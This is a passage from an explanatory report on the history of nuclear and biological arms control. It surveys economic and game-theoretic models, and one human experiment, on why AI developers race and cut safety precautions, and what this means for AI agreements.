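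The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material and tells the agency where it is. Inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers, taking samples and leaving cameras behind. They aim to visit often enough to catch a diversion of material before anyone could finish a bomb, typically every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

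Inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by measuring a random sample of containers. If a country has taken a little material from a fraction $f$ of a large stock of containers, and inspectors measure $n$ of them at random, the chance that they miss every affected container is about $(1-f)^n$. If one container in twenty is affected, 45 measurements give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, and 90 measurements give a 99 percent chance. The IAEA accepts a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, its estimate of what one bomb requires, but critics think half or even an eighth of the agency's estimates could be enough.

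Accounting for declared nuclear material cannot reveal undeclared sites. In the early 1990s Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities. Governments then negotiated Additional Protocols, under which inspectors can visit almost any suspicious location and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's non-nuclear members have accepted one. Even so, the IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

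Inspectors cannot punish a country that cheats. The IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council, but the NPT specifies no penalties, and any member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal, announced it again in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

Nuclear weapons have still spread much more slowly than many people expected. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Historians disagree about how much of this is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany, Japan and South Korea, for example, also had American military protection and faced American pressure not to build their own bombs.

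The NPT suited the two superpowers because it kept other countries out of the race without requiring either superpower to slow down. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The two countries' stockpiles continued to grow, and the world total did not peak until the mid-1980s.

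### Missiles and multiple warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their own long-range nuclear forces in 1972. The SALT I agreement froze the number of strategic ballistic missile launchers on each side and regulated additions to submarine-launched missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both as precedents for limits on AI.

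Limiting defences addressed the security dilemma, in which one country's missile shield prompts its rival to build more missiles. By leaving themselves open to attack, both countries removed this reason to build more missiles.

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other with satellites. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) recounts that SALT I introduced the term "national technical means" for this kind of monitoring. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads, and in the 1970s both countries fitted missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The United States had 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-based missiles for most of the decade, but the number of its strategic warheads roughly doubled.

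SALT I may not have caused this shift. The United States had developed multiple warheads in the 1960s, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and began deploying them in 1970. The ABM Treaty later removed much of that reason, but deployment continued. A ban on multiple warheads would have been hard to verify, and neither government pushed for one that the other could accept, because the United States wanted to keep its lead and the Soviet Union wanted to be able to catch up.

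Later treaties dealt with warheads and added inspections on the ground. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors stationed outside a missile factory could examine any vehicle large enough to hide a banned missile, with an X-ray scanner if necessary. The 1991 START treaty required countries to share data from most missile test flights. Baker notes that every strong inspection system grew out of a weaker one. For instance, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of the long-range missiles they valued more.

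Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for the NPT, missile treaties and test bans. These systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations, but a successful secret violation would not appear in this record. Detection also did not keep the INF Treaty in force. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

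### What remains in force

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads but had not limited those in storage. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. For the first time in decades, no legally binding agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, and the two countries were not negotiating a new one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

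| Agreement | What it limits or limited | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban (1963) | Tests above ground, underwater and in space | In force |
| NPT (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | In force |
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | Ended when the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended when the United States withdrew in 2019 |
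| Comprehensive test ban (1996) | All nuclear tests | Never in force |
| New START (2010) | Deployed long-range warheads and their launchers | Expired in February 2026 |

The surviving agreements control where countries may test nuclear weapons and which countries may have them, but not how many the nuclear powers build. The NPT is also under strain. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, mainly because of a dispute over Iran, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

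After New START expired, Washington and Moscow reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, according to Lewis and Stein's podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement laid out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

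A new agreement would probably have to include China, which makes it harder to choose a ratio. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 operational warheads. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). China has long refused three-way reduction talks because its arsenal is so much smaller. Equal limits would either let China build up or require the other two to make very deep cuts. Limits at today's levels would require China to accept permanent inferiority, as the Baruch Plan would have required of the Soviet Union. One hint of movement came in Shenzhen, where a statement by Xi omitted China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first.

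Missile defence is also becoming an area of competition. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that Golden Dome, the missile shield Trump announced in 2025, could fuel another arms race. The ABM Treaty was meant to prevent such competition.

### Biological weapons

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan all developed biological weapons in the 1930s and 1940s, partly because they feared that their enemies were doing the same. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme. His government had concluded that biological weapons added little to nuclear weapons and that the programme's success might show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

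Biological weapons were comparatively easy to give up because armies did not value them much. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes both chemical and biological weapons as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones. But armies valued chemical weapons more, and governments could not agree to ban the two together, so they negotiated a separate Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. A ban on making and stockpiling chemical weapons followed only in 1993, after the United States had begun producing a new type of nerve-gas shell.

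The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins for which a country has no peaceful or protective reason. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers weapons that had not yet been invented. Compliance is hard to check, however, because the same germs and fermentation tanks can be used to make vaccines or weapons. A limit on the size of guns is easier to verify, since an inspector can measure the barrel.

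The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around 1973 the Soviet government, one of the convention's three depositaries, began a vast expansion of its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

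In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992, twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

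The Soviet Union's motives are still unclear. Some officials apparently believed that the United States was cheating too, which would make the programme a product of the security dilemma. Others may have seen a chance to gain an advantage while the United States kept its promise. The programme also brought money and status to the scientists and officers who ran it. The convention had no inspections, so it could not reassure a government that feared cheating or deter one that wanted an advantage.

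Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the lack of verification to the mixture of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap between peaceful and military uses in most biological research.

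Those obstacles are serious but not always decisive. The chemical industry also consists largely of private companies whose products can be used in weapons, yet inspectors visit their plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. The convention's most intrusive power allows any member to demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none ever has, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

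### How often limits displaced competition

Nearly all the limits governments agreed on covered one category of weapon, place or country. The Baruch Plan, an attempt to control a whole technology, failed. The London treaty of 1930 came closest to covering its whole field, since it limited all the main types of warship, but it lasted only six years. How narrow a limit seems depends on how a category is defined, though. The Biological Weapons Convention could be called narrow because it covers one kind of weapon, or broad because it covers every possible biological weapon.

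Displacement was common too, but the evidence for it varies. A limit causes displacement only if competitors do more of an unrestricted activity than they otherwise would have. The cruiser race is the clearest case, because navies designed their ships to match the treaty's maximum. The 1963 test ban certainly moved some tests underground, though the United States had begun testing there in 1957. The evidence that multiple warheads resulted from displacement is weaker, because they were already being developed. The secret Soviet biological programme grew despite a ban on the activity itself, so it was cheating rather than displacement.

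The ABM Treaty may even have reduced the pressure to build offensive missiles, because the United States needed fewer of them to be sure of getting through limited Soviet defences. The INF Treaty removed a class of American and Soviet missiles for three decades without an obvious race between the two countries to build other weapons in their place, although China, which had not signed, built many missiles of the banned type.

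Displacement often happened because negotiators limited only what they could verify. They left out underground tests and warheads inside missiles partly because nobody could count them from a distance. Competitors were then allowed to continue in those areas, with some confidence that rivals could not see exactly what they were doing. Closing a gap usually required better monitoring, which took years to develop. The superpowers did not accept regular inspections on each other's territory until 15 years after SALT I.

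A limit that shifts competition elsewhere can still be useful if the new competition is less dangerous than the old one. Underground nuclear tests were much less harmful to the public than tests in the open air. Missiles with multiple warheads, however, were more dangerous than the single-warhead missiles they replaced, because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gave each side more reason to strike first in a crisis.

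### When restraint held

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared past successes and failures in arms control. They argue that success depends on whether countries want a limit and whether one is politically and practically feasible. Whether countries want a limit depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. The naval, nuclear and biological cases largely support this view but show that no single condition guarantees success.

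The Biological Weapons Convention was easier to sign because biological weapons had low military value, but the Soviet government did not comply, since it valued them more than the Nixon administration did. The superpowers also limited nuclear missiles, even though these were their most important weapons, probably because neither could expect to win a nuclear war by building more.

This mutual vulnerability is the best explanation for the agreements of the 1970s, but it took time to develop. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. By 1972 each could destroy the other, and an agreement no longer required either to accept defeat in the race. The naval powers were not vulnerable in this way, but they limited their fleets largely because of cost and the freeze on Pacific bases, which made each country safer in its own waters.

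Having few parties also helped. Five countries negotiated the naval limits and two negotiated SALT. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can obtain the technology and when one defection encourages others. The NPT has 191 parties, but most of them had no bomb programme to give up. Only a few dozen countries ever seriously explored building a bomb, and the others could not easily change their minds because the material for one is so difficult and expensive to make.

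Verification helps most when each side would comply if it knew the other was complying. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* points out that no world police force can make a great power comply, so governments enforce most arms control by threatening to stop complying themselves. That threat works only if they can detect a violation in time to respond. Clear limits also help, since it is easier to agree on whether a country has tested a bomb than on whether a fermentation tank is for making weapons.

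Scharre and Lamberth explain in their 2022 study for the think tank CNAS that inspections which reassure a rival about a weapon can also show the rival how to defeat it. Governments partly avoided this problem by letting inspectors check very little. At a missile factory, for example, inspectors could examine what came out of the gate without going inside. Baker thinks similar methods could work for large AI data centres if engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing the data on them.

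Unequal limits were fragile when they required a rising power to stay behind. Japan accepted a smaller navy for 14 years and then refused to continue. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and China still refuses to negotiate while it has a tenth of its rivals' strength. The NPT is openly unequal yet has lasted more than half a century, but it gave countries without bombs benefits in return, including nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either.

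Sceptics argue that arms control works only when it is hardly needed, because countries that can agree on limits are already unlikely to fight. The Washington treaty fits this argument. Its signatories had just fought on the same side and wanted to save money, and the limits failed once one of them prepared for conquest. The nuclear agreements fit it less well. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and they signed SALT I while American forces were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

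## Why developers race: the incentives and the models

AI developers race for four main reasons: they want the prize for being first, they fear a rival's victory, no competitor bears the full risk of a disaster, and they are unsure how far the others have got. These reasons partly determine whether developers could accept limits, as rival governments sometimes did for nuclear weapons. Economists and political scientists have modeled these incentives mathematically. Their models are too simple to forecast anything, but they help identify the conditions that make a race more dangerous.

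### Four reasons to race

The prize can be commercial, such as customers who stay with whichever company first offers a much better product, or it can be military. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dropping out presumably doesn't help much, because a firm that quits would still suffer from any disaster its rivals caused.

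A competitor may also race to stop someone else from winning. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners on safety to catch up, but Russia might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable.

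A disaster would harm many people besides the company that caused it. Suppose a company can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, and the added risk of disaster costs the company $300 million and everyone else $5 billion on average. The company gains by going ahead, although the world as a whole loses. Economists call such a cost to others an externality. Part of this cost falls on rival developers, whose businesses the disaster might also destroy.

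Competitors usually don't know how far their rivals have got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that a competitor that overestimates a rival can put too much into capability and too little into safety. A competitor that learns it is far behind may instead give up, which lowers the risk.

The first nuclear bomb is an example of racing against a rival whose progress was unknown. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. He was wrong, but Stafford and colleagues write that physicists remained worried until the first test in 1945. The United States continued partly because it feared a German bomb. Germany never came close to building one, and it had surrendered two months before the test.

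### Two views of the dilemma

According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, supporters of racing often argue that if their side does not build advanced AI, a rival will. This argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that supporters may overestimate what the winner gains and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

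The race could instead be a coordination problem, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Competitors would then mainly need good evidence that the others have slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence is not enough. An agreement would need penalties, because each side would speed up even if it were certain that the other had stopped.

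Executives' remarks are consistent with either game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Even players in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a pause that bound everyone. A better test would be whether Google or Anthropic would hold back if it knew that its rivals had already stopped and could not restart.

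### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote one of the first formal models of an AI race, and later modellers still start from it. It has four parts:

- Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
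- The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$. The number $e$ is the "enmity" between teams. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that one leads by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below $s - \Delta$, which is then also roughly the rival's expected payoff. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1 - e)$. Overtaking therefore pays when

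$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e), \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can thus set safety no higher than $\Delta/e$ without giving the rival a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the limit is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4, and the chance of disaster drops to 60 percent. If the leader tried for 0.6 at that enmity, the rival could win with safety of almost 0.4, which is better than the $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ it would get by standing aside.

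In this case the leading team always wins, and it would like to be safer. It takes risks only because a rival could otherwise overtake it. It can take full precautions only if its lead is at least $e$.

With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer to the leader. The model draws capabilities at random from the range 0 to $\mu$, so the average lead among $n$ teams is $\mu/(n+1)$. When $\mu = 1$, that is 0.33 for two teams but only 0.17 for five. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

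| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, the race is, surprisingly, safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, in which case they all choose the same safety level. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks with safety because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut back on safety.

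More teams can occasionally lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, then only weak teams take risks. Adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. When $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

The high risks in the table depend heavily on setting $\mu$ at 1, which lets a team with no skill match the most capable one by dropping every precaution. AI companies probably can't gain that much, since skipping tests doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. The model also has a single winner and lets each team choose only once. But its main lesson, that a small lead adds little safety and adds less the more the rivals fear each other, doesn't depend on such extreme numbers.

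### When two firms will slow down by themselves

AI companies, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed $g < 1$. The firms face no risk as long as the more capable one stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk never falls as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

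Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by $\alpha$, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, $\beta$. Firms can race at top speed or "pace", which means advancing along the safety threshold at a fraction $g$ of top speed. In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$. If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta) = 0.5$. If only one slows down, it gives up $(1 - g)\alpha = 1$, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit at the old rate.

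In the paper, what the firms do depends on whether the "effective hazard" is above or below each of these two costs. The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing rate does.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
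| Above $(1 - g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Between the cutoffs, the firms have a coordination problem. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level on the safety threshold each earn about 16 percent more by pacing forever than by racing forever. However, if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5 percent less by slowing down for a while than by racing. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

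Below the lower cutoff, the firms face no dilemma because both earn more by racing. The public may still be in danger, because the firms consider only their own lost profits when weighing the risk of a disaster. Voluntary restraint is least likely in this case, and an outside rule would matter most.

Pacing is easier to sustain if safety research advances faster, the danger is greater, or the firms care more about distant profits. It is harder if capability is already far ahead of safety, because a leading firm would have to wait a long time for safety research to catch up. The firm would lose growth and face danger throughout that wait, so it may prefer to keep racing and hold its lead. In this model, a slowdown that is feasible early may become infeasible if firms delay it.

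Firms can also keep each other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other stops. The threat is weaker if they can hide their strongest models. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model becomes visible to rivals, and starts to earn money, only after a fixed lag. A firm could then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responded. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track and disclose their internal progress.

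### Trust and permanent stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, a firm that stops cannot restart. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm level with its rival has reason to continue as long as the rate at which more capability raises its profit exceeds the disaster rate. In one of their examples, capability alone raises profit at a rate of 0.3, and taking market share from an equal rival adds another 0.5. Firms in this example stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.3 if they don't compete for market share, but may continue until it reaches 0.8 if they do.

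If the firms observe each other perfectly, they never go past that higher limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If the rival takes long enough to notice, however, the firm that stopped would lose ground while the rival kept increasing the danger. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain.

Trust has a similar effect in another version of the model, where each firm suspects that its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

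Better monitoring can make matters worse. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it may wait for the rival to go first, and the rival may reason the same way. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the outcome in which both stop immediately, though a further improvement restores it. This result depends on stopping being permanent, so it applies better to a company that dismantles a programme than to one that pauses training for a month.

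### How much the prize contributes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the race comes from the prize and how much from the externality, the risk each laboratory imposes on the others. In the model, three laboratories pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a fixed share of its computing power, which it chooses, to capability research. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any laboratory wipes out all three.

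Several of the inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The comparison case is a common rule that gives every laboratory the same research share, set at the level that maximises their joint payoff.

| What the laboratories respond to | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
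|---|---|---|---|
| Both the prize and the externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, with each laboratory counting all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The externality, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Slowing down reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, a month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by more than a certain hurdle. For a racing laboratory the hurdle is

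$$Nr + \kappa(N - 1)\pi.$$

Here $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ is the monthly discount rate (how much less a laboratory values profits that arrive a month later), $\kappa$ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the externality for 0.5 and the prize for 7.5. Under a common rule only the impatience remains, so the hurdle is 33 times lower.

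How much of the problem the prize causes depends on whether the prize or the externality is removed first. A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the prize stops rewarding speed first, the chance falls by 63 of those points, which is over 90 percent of the gap. If the externality is removed first, the prize accounts for only 39 percent. The two forces multiply each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger also gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65 percent of the gap. That average falls to 44 percent if full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

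These percentages are less informative than they look, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend exactly half their computing power on capability research. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a fast race, but does not test whether it is that strong. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no contest, however strong, would lead the laboratories to spend that half. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably raise them.

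The common rule also nearly halts capability research. A more modest rule, which delays the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 47 percent.

Halving the contest's sensitivity to early arrival cuts the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. This is the most promising result for sector-specific regulation, since rules that led customers to reward safety more and early arrival less would weaken the same incentive. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories instead of three, and rises to 81 percent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry among more firms raises the danger, but for a different reason. In their model the industry's resources are fixed, and smaller firms shift more of them from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each added laboratory has its own computing power.

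If only one of the three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would achieve.

### When safety improvements encourage risk

Safety research does not always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide when to deploy it. A state can use the most capable version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Using the more capable version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

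If research makes the most capable version somewhat safer, states that would have waited may decide to use it. This is called risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes. In one example with low enmity, the leading and trailing states both hold back as long as using the most capable version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both use the most capable version they have at every stage. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. Further improvements reduce the total risk again, because the states are already taking the most dangerous option.

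Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Major powers have held back from using them for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments that the weapons are good enough to deploy while serious risks remain. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who may already be willing to deploy their most dangerous technology, so safety improvements start to reduce the danger sooner.

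In the same model, a race can be more dangerous when one state is moderately behind than when the rivals are close. A state that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, but one that is moderately behind and strongly averse to losing may gamble on deploying a workable weapon early. Catching up would reduce the risk, because the state could get the same performance from a technology it understood better. The leader may also deploy sooner, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

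### Where the models disagree

The models give conflicting advice on several questions that regulators face. The conflicts come mostly from what competitors in each model can do.

| Model | What competitors choose | Can they react to each other? | Effect of better safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A safety level, once | No | Not modelled |
| Stafford and colleagues | When to deploy, and how capable a version | Yes | Can raise or lower the risk |
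| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Speed, at every moment | Yes | Makes pacing easier |
| Gan | A fixed share of computing power for research | No | Lowers the risk, but laboratories speed up |

The models differ on whether safety research discourages or encourages racing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it raises the speed at which firms can advance without any risk, so racing offers less of an advantage over pacing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it makes the riskiest option less risky and therefore more attractive. Gan finds a milder version of the second effect. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their old speed, but they accelerate, so it falls only to 66 percent. Both effects are plausible, and a given piece of research could have either. A test that shows how far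 developers can safely go helps those who pace, while a filter that blocks some of an unsafe model's harmful answers also makes that model easier to release.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capabilities raises the risk, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* supports disclosure. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so they can use information to learn how close the race is but not to reward a rival's restraint. Firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can do both because they can adjust their speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities is usually safer than private information, except in races where a small lead is highly decisive. In those races, states cut safety drastically when they learn that a rival is close. AI companies do react to each other, so the case for disclosure seems stronger, unless they come to believe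 that the first to cross some threshold will win permanently.

The models also differ on whether a large lead is safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a large lead always improves safety when capabilities are public, because the highest score is certain to win and the runner-up has no reason to gamble on overtaking a distant leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, luck also affects who wins, so a state that is behind can still win by acting recklessly. Export controls that widen the American lead over China might therefore make American companies more careful and Chinese companies less careful. Judging by this model, the outcome depends on how hostile the two countries are and how useful China's existing AI is.

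Sharing discoveries also gives mixed results. Gan calculates that if all laboratories published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its own research added. But companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Stafford and colleagues warn that openness can make a competitor that was too weak to matter capable enough to gamble.

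All of these models assume that competitors calculate their own interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined this assumption with human players.

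## What experiments and company conduct show about racing and safety

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play companies racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. The 340 people who finished played in pairs, and whoever had advanced further at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Players who tied split the prize.

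In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development before seeing the other's choice.

| Choice | Steps forward | Units earned if the rival plays Safe | Units earned if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe was the better choice in any single round, whatever the rival did. Its cost came at the end, when the winner (or both players, after a tie) could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

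$$p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{rounds in which the player chose Unsafe}}{\text{all rounds}}.$$

The maximum risk, $p_{\max}$, was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so players never knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds.

A little risk-taking raised expected earnings even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. For example, in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize but runs a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected 99 units. Choosing Unsafe every round lowers the expected earnings to 12 units.

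### What the players did

After the first round, people chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They had also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

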